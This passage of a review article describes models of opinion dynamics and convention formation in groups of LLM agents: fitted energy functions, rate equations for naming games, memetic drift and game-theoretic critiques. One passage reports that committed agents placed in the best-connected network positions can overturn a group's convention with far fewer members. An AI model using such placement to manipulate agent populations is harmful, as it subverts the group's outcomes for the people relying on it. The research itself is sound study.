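| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.91 | 0.51 | 1.76 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.94 | 0.36 | 2.34 | 0.32 |

Only GPT-4o-mini on political statements moved away from its opponents to any real extent. Among the four models' political groups, the single-coupling rule also did best on GPT-4o-mini's.

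The new rule still has an energy function, with F and U in place of +1 and −1, because each tie has the same weight for both agents. The researchers built this symmetry into the experiment and the formula, so the fit cannot show whether some agents influence others more than they are influenced in return.

The leaning gᵢ depends on the text of the persona and the question. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The formula for gᵢ uses three numbers for the persona, three for the question and the nine products of a persona number and a question number. With a constant, that makes 16 fitted weights, which give a leaning for any persona on any question, including questions left out of the fit. The researchers fitted these weights and the couplings to the changes between one round and the next on half of the questions, and tested the rule on the other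 half.

### One agent's update

The rule uses the raw sum of the neighbours' votes, so four agreeing neighbours pull four times as hard as one. This matters for reusing the fitted couplings, but the researchers standardised the inputs (rescaled them to a common spread) before fitting and do not state whether they converted the published values back to the original units. They add β⁺ to β₀, which makes sense only if both measure the pull per neighbour, so the examples below assume this.

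Suppose an agent running on GPT-4o-mini has three friends, one opponent and a leaning of g = −1 on a political statement, so that without any messages it would agree with probability 0.27. If two friends and the opponent agree with the statement and the third friend disagrees, the exponent is 3.00 × (1 + 1 − 1) − 0.47 × 1 − 1 = 1.53, and the agent agrees with probability 0.82. If one of the two agreeing friends changes sides, the exponent becomes −4.47 and the probability drops to 0.01. For a Gemma agent with the same leaning and messages, the probability would drop from 0.55 to 0.14. GPT-4o-mini follows the majority of its friends closely, while Gemma is far less predictable.

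A raw sum and an average are hard to tell apart when agents have three or four neighbours, but they differ greatly on networks with hubs. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told agents running on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model how many of the accounts they followed supported a post, and asked whether they would share it. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, the probability that an agent would share it was at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. A rule based on the average predicts the same probability in both cases. A raw sum of +1 and −1 votes does worse, because it falls from −6 to −60 and so predicts less sharing with 100 contacts. Staying silent about a post is not the same as voting against it, so these results do not contradict the fit by El and colleagues,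 but they suggest measuring the response again before applying the rule to agents with dozens of contacts.

### How well the rule predicts

Plain accuracy is a poor test here because agents seldom change their votes, so a rule that always predicts "no change" would score well while missing every change. El and colleagues therefore sort the observed votes into four classes, by whether the agent switched or stayed and whether it ended on +1 or −1, and average the accuracy over the four. Always predicting no change scores 50% on this balanced accuracy, and so does always predicting the same option.

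The rule is tested in two ways. In the one-step test, it predicts the next round's votes from the real votes in the current round. In a rollout, it gets only the votes cast before any messages, then works from its own predictions for eight rounds. The table gives the results of both tests for mathematics and politics, on random networks that were not used to fit the rule. The mean-field baseline replaces the neighbours' votes with the average vote of all 32 agents, and the copying baseline assumes that every agent keeps its first vote.

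| Model and questions | One step: fitted rule | One step: mean-field | Rollout: fitted rule | Rollout: mean-field | Rollout: copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, politics | 86.3 | 59.2 | 77.2 | 57.2 | 64.0 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B, politics | 75.1 | 67.9 | 66.8 | 65.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, politics | 78.8 | 65.6 | 69.2 | 65.5 | 65.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, politics | 80.8 | 53.6 | 69.5 | 57.4 | 61.7 |
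| GPT-4o-mini, maths | 85.0 | 65.3 | 65.9 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B, maths | 80.8 | 72.7 | 68.4 | 68.3 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, maths | 85.2 | 73.4 | 64.2 | 61.1 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 76.4 | 64.5 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 56.8 |

One step ahead, the fitted rule scores 75 to 86 and beats every baseline by a wide margin. Much of this advantage comes from knowing who reads whose messages, which the mean-field baseline ignores. In rollouts, which predict several rounds ahead, the scores fall to between 61 and 77, and for some models the advantage nearly vanishes. On mathematics, the fitted rule scores 60.8 against the mean-field baseline's 60.5 for Llama, and 68.4 against 68.3 for Gemma, so ignoring the network barely worsens predictions of where those agents will stand several rounds later.

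Another baseline keeps only the leaning g and removes all influence from other agents. It scores between 45 and 51 for every model except Gemma, where it scores about 60. The embeddings therefore contribute little on new questions, and most of the rule's success comes from the neighbours' current votes.

The fitted rule's rollouts look worse under plain accuracy. On mathematics, the mean-field baseline beats the rule for Gemma (84.2 to 81.5) and Qwen (68.6 to 65.4). For Llama, always predicting the more common answer scores 77.9, against 77.5 for the rule. Even one step ahead, copying beats the rule for Gemma on politics (81.1 to 79.7), though a continuous-time variant that combines each agent's current vote with the pull on it raises the rule's score to 83.6. Balanced accuracy is still a fair choice for predicting which agents will switch, but it gives switches half of the total weight even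 though they are rare.

The rule also transferred to other kinds of network, though the researchers tested this only with GPT-4o-mini. They used square grids with four neighbours per agent, triangular grids with six, and "low-rank" networks, in which every agent's list of ties is a combination of ten basic patterns. One-step scores were between 85 and 98. Rollout scores ranged from 59.7, for mathematics on the triangular grid, to 89.3, for politics on the low-rank networks. Some of these networks may simply be easier to predict. The two grids, for example, have no unfriendly ties, and the single-coupling rule did nearly as well on them as the full one.

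In a further test, GPT-4o-mini agents reconsidered their opinions at random times instead of all at once. The continuous-time variant, refitted to these runs, beat every baseline in plain rollout accuracy, but it beat copying by only one or two points. For politics on unseen networks, it scored 78.5, compared with 76.9 for copying.

### A mixed group with newer models

The four models in the main experiment are weak by 2026 standards, so El and colleagues built one group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6-sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each of the 32 personas appeared twice, once with each model. They refitted the rule on half of the questions and tested it on the other half.

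Predicting one step ahead, the rule scored 81.9 on politics and 80.0 on mathematics, about the same as for the older models. The mean-field baseline scored 57.3 and 75.0. In rollouts, the rule scored clearly higher on politics (70.4 to 56.3), but the mean-field baseline scored higher on mathematics (70.9 to 67.4), both overall and for each model's agents separately. So on mathematics, the group's average opinion predicted later votes better than the detailed map of friends and opponents did.

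This result is encouraging for physics-style models in general, because simple rules still work with newer and mixed agents, but it is weaker support for this particular energy function. The test covers only one network, used for both fitting and testing, with one run per question, so it doesn't show whether the fitted values carry over to another mixed group. The agents again had to answer without reasoning, which removes much of what distinguishes a model like GPT-5.6-sol from its predecessors.

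### What the fitted numbers mean

El and colleagues use the fitted rule to explain why conviction grows. They run it for 500 steps at each of 41 temperatures T between 0.05 and 20, and find the temperature at which the net opinion fluctuates most, which marks the transition between order and disorder. For every model and question type, this temperature is on average above T = 1, the setting that matches the observed agents. The observed groups are therefore on the ordered side of the transition, where an undecided group is unstable.

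A rough calculation shows how far above the threshold they are. An agent with 3.5 ties, half of them friendly, is subject to a total pull of 1.75 × (F + U) when all its neighbours agree, and half of this corresponds to βJ. That makes βJ 2.8 for GPT-4o-mini on mathematics but only 1.04 for Gemma on politics. Since the mean-field formula overstates order on sparse networks, groups of Gemma agents discussing politics may be close to the transition. The temperature sweep was also calculated from the fitted rule, and the researchers did not test whether making real agents noisier would break their consensus.

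The second result is that the ties between agents favour consensus. Two hostile camps can last only if opponents repel each other about as strongly as friends attract, or if the agents' own leanings keep them apart. With F between 0.99 and 3.03 and U never below −0.47, repulsion is far too weak to sustain two camps on its own. How much this depends on the prompt's wording is unclear. "Sources you tend to disagree with" describes opponents mildly, and a prompt that called them liars might produce a more negative U.

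Third, El and colleagues split the couplings again, according to whether the neighbour currently holds the correct answer. In all four models, friends had more weight when they were correct. For GPT-4o-mini, a friend's weight was 3.22 when correct and 2.91 when wrong, and an opponent's was 0.23 when correct and 0.08 when wrong. They conclude that correct neighbours have more influence and that this moves groups towards the correct answer.

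Some algebra shows what this amounts to. Let y be the correct answer, +1 or −1, and suppose that a friend has weight a when correct and b when wrong. The friend's contribution to the exponent is a·y in the first case and −b·y in the second. A single expression covers both:

½(a + b)·sⱼ + ½(a − b)·y

Adding up the contributions of k friends gives

½(a + b) Σⱼ sⱼ + ½k(a − b)·y

The first term is an ordinary coupling with the average weight. The second is a field that points towards the truth regardless of how anyone votes, and it grows with the number of neighbours. Opponents add a similar field with their own weights. For a GPT-4o-mini agent with two friends and two opponents, the combined field is ½ × (2 × 0.31 + 2 × 0.15) = 0.46. If one friend and one opponent choose the right answer, the other two choose the wrong one, and the agent has no leaning of its own, it chooses the right answer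 61 per cent of the time. In an ordered group, a field of this size can determine which consensus forms.

Because the extra term is a field, the rule keeps its energy function. The algebra also weakens the explanation, because the same votes would result if correct agents argued no better than the others but every message, whichever side it took, helped the reader think about the problem. An agent's own mathematical ability could also produce much of the effect. The fitted leaning g describes a question with three numbers and doesn't use the correct answer, so any tendency to get new problems right without help has to appear elsewhere in the fit. Changing the number of neighbours would help separate these explanations, since a field due to messages should be seven times as strong for an agent with seven ties as for an agent with one, while the effect of ability should not depend on the number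 of ties.

### Another energy function, for unequal models

Energy functions can also describe which model prevails in a mixed group. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) grouped eight agents each from a large, a medium and a small model of the same family. In random pairs, one agent told the other a meaningless five-letter label. Each agent remembered the last 20 labels it had heard, and at the start its memory contained only its own model's label. In all seven families tested, the group most often settled on the strongest model's label.

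To explain this, Minegishi and colleagues write the energy as −½ Σₖ wₖxₖ², where xₖ is the share of label k in what the agents say and wₖ is the strength of the model that introduced it. Full agreement on label k has an energy of −wₖ/2, so agreement on the strongest model's label is the deepest energy well. For Gemma 4, the fitted strengths were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52, and 78 per cent of the runs ended in the deepest well. The predicted changes in each round had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual changes, which accounts for about 42 per cent of their variance. Minegishi and colleagues estimated the strengths from these same runs, so their energy function is a good description of those runs, while El and colleagues did a harder test by applying theirs to new questions.

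### Forecasting the mix of outcomes

The four repeats of each set-up show how much any rule could predict, because they use the same personas, question and network and differ only in the random sampling of the language model's words. They often ended differently. For example, one group might keep its initial majority while another lost it. Sometimes the network did determine the outcome. On one question, all four repeats stayed on their initial side with a random network, and all four crossed to the other side with a square grid, but El and colleagues note that such cases are uncommon.

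For this reason they also compare the overall mix of outcomes. They simulate groups by drawing votes at random from the probabilities the fitted rule assigns, then count how many groups converge, stay split, keep their majority, lose it or reverse it. The simulated shares differ from the real ones by about 3 percentage points on average for mathematics and 5 for politics, and the largest gap is about 10 points. The shares are this close even though simulated agents switch back and forth too often, because that error mostly cancels out in the group totals. A developer could use the rule to estimate how often groups of a certain design will reverse their first majority, but it is not reliable for predicting whether a particular group will.

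The rule records only which side each message supports, so a valid proof and a bad guess count the same if they favour the same option. This may account for part of the remaining uncertainty. El and colleagues call this loss of content the main limitation of their method and suggest adding embeddings of the messages. Questions with more than two answers would also need a different energy function, such as the Potts model, which Okawa uses for debates. In that model, two agents lower the energy only if they choose the same option.

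The researchers also did not intervene in any group to test the rule's predictions. They could have removed a tie, planted a message or changed a few starting votes, and then checked whether the group moved as the fitted couplings imply. F and U therefore only summarise how votes moved together in undisturbed groups, whereas a developer who wants to prevent a bad consensus by rewiring the network needs to know how a group responds to such a change.

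## The case for population dynamics: conventions, chance and group size

El and colleagues describe a group by its agents' current votes and give every arrangement of votes an energy. Population dynamics uses no energy function and instead tracks what each agent remembers. Researchers measure what an agent with a given memory does next, then calculate how meetings between agents change the number of agents with each memory. The calculation works even if the group doesn't move toward lower energy. It also shows how much of the outcome is due to chance, which depends on group size.

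### Conventions from paired meetings

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether agents settle on a shared convention when nobody asks them to. (Ariel Flint Ashery is the Flint in "Flint and colleagues".) In the naming game it used, a program repeatedly picks two agents at random, and each agent names one letter from a list of ten. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. The prompt describes a partnership between two players and does not mention a wider group. It shows the agent its last five meetings, with both players' letters and points, and lists the ten letters in a new random order each time.

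Each group of 24 agents ran on a single model: Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model, the groups converged on a single letter. If a round is as many meetings as the group has agents, three of the models converged within 15 rounds, and Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 needed about as many rounds.

Some letters became the convention far more often than others, even though all ten were equally good, and the favourites differed between models. This bias did not always appear in agents' first choices. Agents running on Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no significant preference among the letters before their first meeting.

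Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in a smaller game with two letters, Q and M, played by Llama 3.1. Agents chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first meeting and 48.7 per cent in their second, neither significantly different from half. In the third, they chose it 56.3 per cent of the time. By then an agent may have had two mismatches. If it played M against Q and then Q against M, it plays M next with probability 0.85, but with the letters swapped, it plays Q next with probability only 0.45. Most bias tests examine a model before it has any memory, so they cannot reveal this preference.

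### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the agents may have been reproducing training data about such games. They showed the rules to 14 models and asked whether the set-up resembled anything in social science. Most identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Fewer predicted that the game would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also pointed out that the simulation code narrows an agent's list of words to the last one that matched, which makes further matches likely.

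In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli asked models whether they were playing against one player or a population, and the models always answered one player. If each pair kept the first letter it matched on, as the models recommended, different pairs would keep different letters and the group would never agree. The models' knowledge of the game also does not explain why one letter wins more often than another.

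The reply is convincing about the bias, but less so about convergence. In the two-letter game, agents repeated their letter after 99.4 per cent of matches in the first meeting and switched after 97.3 per cent of mismatches. Models could easily have learned this rule from textbooks, and it accounts for much of the group's convergence. But the rule's origin matters little for predicting groups, as long as researchers can measure the rule. Flint and colleagues later measured it without narrowing any list, using agents that remember their last five meetings.

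### Overturning a convention

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group holds its convention. They started groups with every agent remembering only the group's conventional letter, and added committed agents that always play the other letter. Nothing identifies the committed agents to their partners, so they influence the group only through ordinary meetings (*Indirect tipping* (2026) specifies this lack of identification for a later version of the game). The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that converts the rest of the group.

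The critical mass of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3 70B (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent for Llama 2 70B. It was larger when the group had settled on the letter the model tends to converge on, which Ashery and colleagues call the strong convention. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weak convention without any committed agents. In similar games with people, Damon Centola and colleagues found that conventions also form spontaneously and that about 25 per cent of the group can overturn one.

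For most models, a takeover counted only if it happened within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might succeed given more time. In one run in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), however, six committed agents in a group of 24 took over completely in 162 meetings, or about seven rounds, well within that limit.

### The rate equation

Calling a language model for every meeting limits these experiments to small groups. Flint and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring each model's behaviour once and storing it. They restricted the game to two words. A meeting can then leave one of four records in an agent's memory, because the agent and its partner each said one of two words. An agent remembers up to five meetings, so the number of possible memories is

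1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365

For each memory, the researchers gave the model the corresponding prompt and recorded the probability it assigned to each word. A simulated agent looks up its memory in the resulting table and picks a word at random with those probabilities. According to Shamim Quadir of City St George's, University of London, the simulations ranged from two agents to a million.

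The stored tables match the live models well. For Phi-4 with a memory of three meetings, Flint and colleagues compared each of 64 table entries with 1,000 live answers. Four entries differed significantly at the 5 per cent level, when about three would be expected to by chance. The effects of group size also matched in the three cases they checked with live agents. However, the models had to choose a word before any reasoning, so the tables describe immediate reactions. This matters most for QwQ-32B, which normally reasons at length before answering.

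To predict very large groups, let xₖ be the share of agents with memory k. The shares change according to

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

where Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term removes agents from memory k, because a meeting replaces their memory with a new one. The double sum adds agents that arrive at k from any meeting. One unit of time is one meeting per agent, which is half a round, since each meeting involves two agents.

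A version with a memory of one meeting shows how the equation works. Suppose an agent always repeats its word after a match, and after a mismatch says word A with probability r. Let a be the probability that a randomly chosen agent says A. Both agents in a meeting say A with probability a², and they differ with probability 2a(1 − a), so

da/dt = a² + 2ra(1 − a) − a = (2r − 1) a(1 − a)

If r = 0.55, word A spreads from any starting share. Agents with no initial preference go from an even split to 98 per cent A after about 39 meetings each. A large group in which only 30 per cent initially say A also ends up on A, because the initial preference applies only once, while the reaction to mismatches applies at every meeting.

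Both a = 0 and a = 1 are fixed points, where the shares stop changing. Here a = 1 is stable, since the group returns to it after a small disturbance, and a = 0 is unstable. In the full equation, both kinds of consensus can be stable, because an agent that remembers five matches may ignore one mismatch. Each stable consensus then has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the group reaches it. Flint and colleagues found that for most models and word pairs, either only the strong consensus is stable, or both are stable and the usual starting point, with all memories empty, lies in the basin of the strong one.

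### Biases that groups amplify, create and reverse

Flint and colleagues simulated four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) with eleven word pairs, most of them taken from social stereotypes. In groups of 24, the group's choice differed from its members' individual preferences in three ways. Groups amplified a preference for "Mexican" over "American", settling on "Mexican" more often than individual agents picked it. Groups created a preference for "African" over "White", usually converging on "African" although individual agents had no preference. Groups also reversed their members' initial preference for "straight" over "gay" and converged on "gay". In the classical naming game, agents have a fixed bias and groups can only amplify it.

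The same starting preference can also lead different models to opposite results. Individual agents treated "her" and "his" almost identically in all four models, but groups running on QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her", and those running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

Larger groups were more predictable for every model and word pair. With GPT-4o, "African" beat "White" in 60 per cent of runs with 3 agents, 72 per cent with 10, 98 per cent with 100 and all runs with 1,000. In a small group, a few early meetings can give either word a majority, which the other agents then copy. In a large group of N agents, chance shifts each word's share by only about 1/√N, so groups that start from the same point follow the rate equation to the same outcome.

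The group size at which the winner became certain was 2 agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for QwQ-32B choosing between "Black" and "White". Group size can also change the type of bias. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of at least six agents, so tests on pairs would have missed it.

Group size also had an effect when agents added short explanations to their words, but Flint and colleagues did not establish whether reversals occur in that version of the game. Their main results come from groups in which every agent used the same model, and the models tested were released in 2024 and early 2025.

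### Groups that do not settle

Two word pairs were exceptions to this pattern. For "old" and "young" and for "less" and "more", small groups of Llama agents settled on one word, but large groups kept using both. According to the rate equation, both kinds of consensus are unstable for "less" and "more", so a large group moves away from either. For "old" and "young", one is unstable and the other is on the boundary between stable and unstable. Small groups can still agree because a run of chance matches can bring them to a consensus.

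A few small groups running on QwQ-32B also failed to agree on "husband" or "wife". In this case the weak consensus is on the stability boundary, so a group that drifts towards it by chance may stay nearby without settling. Large groups avoid this problem because they go straight to the strong consensus.

### What determines the critical mass

The one-meeting version of the rate equation also shows why one convention can be so much harder to overturn than the other. Suppose everyone says A and a fraction p of the group then commits to B. Word A disappears among the remaining agents once

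p > 2 − 1/r

With r = 0.55, the critical mass is 18 per cent, and with r = 0.6 it is 33 per cent. If only 10 per cent commit when r = 0.55, the others end up saying A half the time, a mixed outcome like those Ashery and colleagues saw below the critical mass. In the other direction, when everyone says B, a single agent committed to A is in principle enough to overturn the convention. Small differences in how agents react to mismatches therefore greatly affect how secure a convention is.

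*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the stored tables to measure the critical mass for groups of 10,000 agents. The table below gives the median over word pairs, first when any two agents can meet and then when each agent has four fixed partners chosen at random.

| Model | Strong word, anyone meets | Weak word, anyone meets | Strong word, four partners | Weak word, four partners |
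|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 0.2% | 30.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 10.2% | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 23.0% | 42.2% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 26.2% | 12.8% | 10.2% |

Fixed partners made conventions easier to overturn in GPT-4o and Phi-4 groups, but made a strong convention among Llama agents harder to overturn. The position of the committed agents mattered even more. On a network where a few agents have many partners, the median critical mass was 3 per cent when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent when they were placed at random and 35 per cent when they had the fewest partners. An attacker who can choose the best-connected positions therefore needs far fewer agents than one whose agents are placed at random.

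### When agreement is a lottery

Flint and colleagues start from a measured table of behaviour. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, asks what happens in a much simpler model, in which agents have no preferences at all. Each agent has a probability for each of K labels. At each meeting, one agent speaks and another listens. The speaker draws a label at random from its own probabilities, and the listener shifts towards it:

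x′ = (1 − α)x + αy

Here x is the listener's list of probabilities, y is a list with 1 for the label it heard and 0 for the rest, and the adaptation rate α sets how far one message moves the listener. If α = 0.2, a listener evenly split between "cat" and "dog" that hears "cat" moves to 60 per cent "cat". It is now more likely to say "cat", so an arbitrary first choice can spread. Tanaka calls this process "memetic drift", after genetic drift, in which chance alone can spread a gene.

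To measure agreement, Tanaka averages the agents' probabilities for each label, squares the averages and adds them up. The result, U, is 1/K when the group is evenly divided and 1 when everyone is certain of the same label. One message moves the group average by α(y − x)/N. Starting from an even split, the average squared length of y − x is 1 − 1/K, so U rises in the first meeting by an average of

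(α²/N²)(1 − 1/K)

The increase comes entirely from speakers drawing a single label. If they sent their full list of probabilities, an evenly split group would stay evenly split. If they sent m labels drawn independently, the noise would partly average out and the increase would be m times smaller.

The group therefore needs on the order of mN²/α² meetings to approach agreement. For 24 agents with m = 1 and α = 0.2, this is 14,400 meetings, or 600 rounds. Tanaka chose the value 0.2 for simulations and did not measure it in a language model. Because the time is proportional to 1/α², agents with α = 0.6 would need 1,600 meetings.

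A slight preference changes the outcome in large groups. Suppose there are two labels and a speaker multiplies the odds of one of them by e^h. The probability that this label wins from an even start is approximately

1 / (1 + exp(−mNh/α))

Suppose h = 0.01, so that an evenly split agent says the favoured label 50.25 per cent of the time. With α = 0.2 and m = 1, that label wins 60 per cent of the time in a group of 8, 77 per cent in a group of 24, and practically always in a group of 800. The outcome shifts from being mostly chance to mostly reflecting the agents' preference around N = α/(mh), which here is 20 agents. Faster learners need a larger group for the same preference to decide the outcome, because each random message moves them further.

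Tanaka saw this change in groups of GPT-4o agents that had to call something either "Dog" or "Cat". With 8 agents, the winner varied from run to run, and with 800, "Cat" won consistently. Debates among language models usually involve three to ten of them, so chance may decide the outcome there too. If so, a unanimous verdict is weak evidence that the group reached it by reasoning. Repeating the discussion with fresh agents would show whether the verdict recurs.

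### How well the drift model fits

Tanaka also tested the time scale on GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, using groups of 2 to 32 agents, three invented labels and no reward for matching. The initial rise in U fell roughly as 1/N², and the time to agreement grew roughly as N², as predicted. The result for time is less secure because each size had only five runs, and the averages left out runs that had not agreed by round 30, when every run stopped. Omitting these slowest runs probably makes large groups look faster than they are.

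Drift alone does not explain the naming game with rewards. Tanaka's time scale, measured in rounds, is proportional to the number of agents, N, so 200 agents should take about eight times as many rounds as 24. Ashery and colleagues found that groups of both sizes took about the same number of rounds, and Flint and colleagues found that the typical time at first grows only as the logarithm of N. Agents that react to several remembered meetings can reinforce an early majority, whereas Tanaka's agents, on average, reproduce the current shares.

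The formula for the winner also has limited success on those games. With GPT-4o, "African" beat "White" in 72 per cent of runs with 10 agents. If h/α is chosen to match this figure, the formula predicts that "White" will win fewer than one in 10,000 runs with 100 agents, but it won about one in 50. The formula correctly predicts that preference matters more and chance less as groups grow, but for this pair the change is much slower than predicted. Tanaka presents the model as a baseline, like the ideal gas law, which leaves out most of what real gases do.

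### Why size seems to have opposite effects

De Marzo and colleagues studied whether every agent ends up with the same opinion, and found that agents stop agreeing when groups become too large. Flint and colleagues mainly studied a different question, which word wins, and found that large groups are more predictable.

The two studies also defined agreement differently. Flint and colleagues count a group as agreed when 98 per cent of recent meetings were matches, while De Marzo and colleagues require unanimity. If 1 per cent of agents say the other word, about 2 per cent of meetings fail, so a group of 1,000 with ten dissenters can meet Flint's definition but not De Marzo's.

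The agents also had different information. In De Marzo and colleagues' study, agents read a list that grew with the group, and some older models followed the majority less reliably when the list was long. In the naming game, an agent sees five meetings whether the group has ten members or a million. Agents that have seen only matches also almost never deviate. In the two-letter game, Llama 3.1 agents repeated the letter at least 98.9 per cent of the time after two matches.

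De Marzo and colleagues swapped their letters at random, which cancels weak preferences that could decide the winner. The groups they studied later, which had meaningful opinions, were predictable in the same way as those in the naming game, so a large group can be predictable without being unanimous. Large groups of Llama agents never settled on "old" or "young", so meeting in pairs does not guarantee agreement either.

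### What this approach predicts and what it needs

Given a table of behaviour, the rate equation predicts which word a large group will choose, whether the group will settle and how stable the result is. Simulations with the same table also give the critical mass and the odds for small groups. Neither method has to be fitted to group behaviour, which is an advantage over the energy functions of El and colleagues and of Minegishi and colleagues.

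The difficulty is the table, which needs 1,365 entries for each model and each pair of words, and these entries hold only for the prompt used to measure them. Doubling the memory from five meetings to ten raises the number to about 1.4 million. With a memory of five and the ten letters of the original experiment, the table would need about ten billion entries. Agents that exchange arguments have no such list of possible memories, so researchers would first have to find a shorter description.

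De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, tried to manage with two numbers. In their version, each agent keeps a list of words. A speaker proposes a word from its list, and the language model decides for the listener whether to accept it. If it accepts, both agents discard all their other words, and if not, the listener adds the word to its list. Let π be the probability of accepting a word already on the list and φ the probability of accepting a new one. For two words in a large group, one word gains on the other if

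3π − 2φ − 1 > 0

Accepting known words moves the group toward agreement, while accepting new ones makes agents abandon words they already share with others. For the group to reach agreement, π must exceed one third if agents never accept new words, and two thirds if they accept half of them.

These two numbers did not reliably predict what groups of 150 agents did. For Phi-3 14B at the highest sampling temperature, π was about 0.30 and φ almost zero, so the formula predicted no consensus, but the groups reached one. This may be a finite-size effect. At the lowest temperature, π was 0.75, but the groups were slower to agree because each agent first collected about 34 words. The prompt may also have distorted the measurements. It asked "Do we add w to the list?", where w is the proposed word, and a model might sensibly answer no if the word is already there. De Nobili and colleagues did not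 test other wordings.

A table of behaviour is also not enough if agents have regular partners, because the rate equation assumes that agents meet at random. Passaro and colleagues tested this with the same tables. Llama agents with four fixed partners each always agreed on either "old" or "young", even in groups of 100,000. When they reshuffled the partners before every meeting, the groups never agreed, so agreement depended on neighbours meeting repeatedly. The winning word was usually the same on every network, but GPT-4o groups of 100,000 chose "she" over "he" in every run when anyone could meet anyone, and "he" in every run when each agent had four fixed partners.

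## The case for game theory: agents that pursue goals and anticipate each other

Fitted curves and stored tables both record how an agent responds to what others have already done, and predictions based on them assume that it will keep responding the same way. Game theorists reject that assumption for agents with goals. A spin in a magnet does not anticipate its neighbours, and its response to them stays the same even if someone works out the rule it follows. But a seller choosing a price has to consider how its rivals will react, and it has a reason to change its pricing rule if it learns that a rival has worked it out. On this view, a fitted curve describes behaviour under one set of incentives and expectations, and predicting behaviour under another set requires a theory of what the agents want.

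### The Lucas critique

Economists had this argument about their own models in the 1970s, when governments compared policies using equations fitted to past data. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that such equations could forecast the next few quarters well and still be useless for comparing policies. People's decisions depend on what they expect, and a new policy changes what they expect. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

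One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Each firm sees the price of its own product but not the general price level. When its price rises, it cannot tell whether demand for its product has grown or all prices have gone up. Firms therefore produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected:

output above trend = c × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

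Suppose c = 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2 per cent for years. In a year with 4 per cent inflation, output is 1 per cent above trend, and a statistician who fits a line to such years finds a stable trade-off between inflation and output. If the government then holds inflation at 4 per cent permanently, the line predicts that output will stay 1 per cent above trend. But firms come to expect 4 per cent, and output returns to trend. The number c also falls if the general price level becomes more erratic, because a firm then learns less about its own market from its own price.

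In a group of AI agents, the fitted β or J takes the place of c, and a policy is anything the developer can change, such as a reward for agreeing. Unlike Lucas's firms, a language model usually has fixed weights during use, so the same prompt gives the same probabilities. But the prompt contains the agent's goal and history, and when these change, its response to a majority can change too. A published theory can also affect later models if developers include it in the training data, as Barrie and Törnberg suspected had happened with the naming game.

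Lucas conceded that his argument is "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting. By the same reasoning, the one-step predictions of El and colleagues are fairly safe as long as nobody changes the set-up, but forecasts of what happens after a developer rewrites the agents' instructions are not.

### Two complaints about neglected theory

Physicists who apply statistical mechanics to markets and incomes call their field econophysics. In 2006 four economists sympathetic to it, Mauro Gallegati, Steve Keen, Thomas Lux and Paul Ormerod, published "Worrying trends in econophysics". They complained that econophysicists ignored existing work in economics, resisted rigorous statistics and expected to find universal laws in many areas of economic life. They were most concerned about the models, including those in which some physicists explained the distribution of income by letting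 people exchange money at random, as colliding gas molecules exchange energy. Collisions conserve energy, but production in an industrial economy creates income.

The physicist Joseph McCauley, in *Response to Worrying Trends in Econophysics*, agreed with much of this but disputed some of the criticism and part of the proposed remedy. Ormerod (2016), in *Ten years after "Worrying trends in econophysics"*, credited the field with adding important knowledge but still listed its neglect of the economics literature and its weak statistics as obstacles to wider influence.

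The complaint about universal laws is relevant to De Marzo's remark that every tested model follows the same mathematical law. De Marzo and colleagues have better evidence than most econophysicists had, since they could repeat their experiment at will. But their agents had no goal, so the experiment could not show whether the law still holds when agents lose something by agreeing or disagreeing.

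Research on groups of language models has a similar problem, according to *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, a 2025 position paper by La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues. For decades, computer scientists have studied multi-agent systems, in which several programs pursue their own goals. La Malfa and colleagues argue that much recent work borrows that field's vocabulary without its principles. They find fault with how this work handles the social side of agency, the design of environments, communication, and the measurement of emergent behaviour. For example, what researchers call cooperation is often a script the developer wrote, with no negotiation or reasoning about others' intentions.

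This criticism can also support using spin models. If present agents rarely reason about each other's intentions, a spin model may describe them quite well, and game theory becomes necessary only as developers build agents that do.

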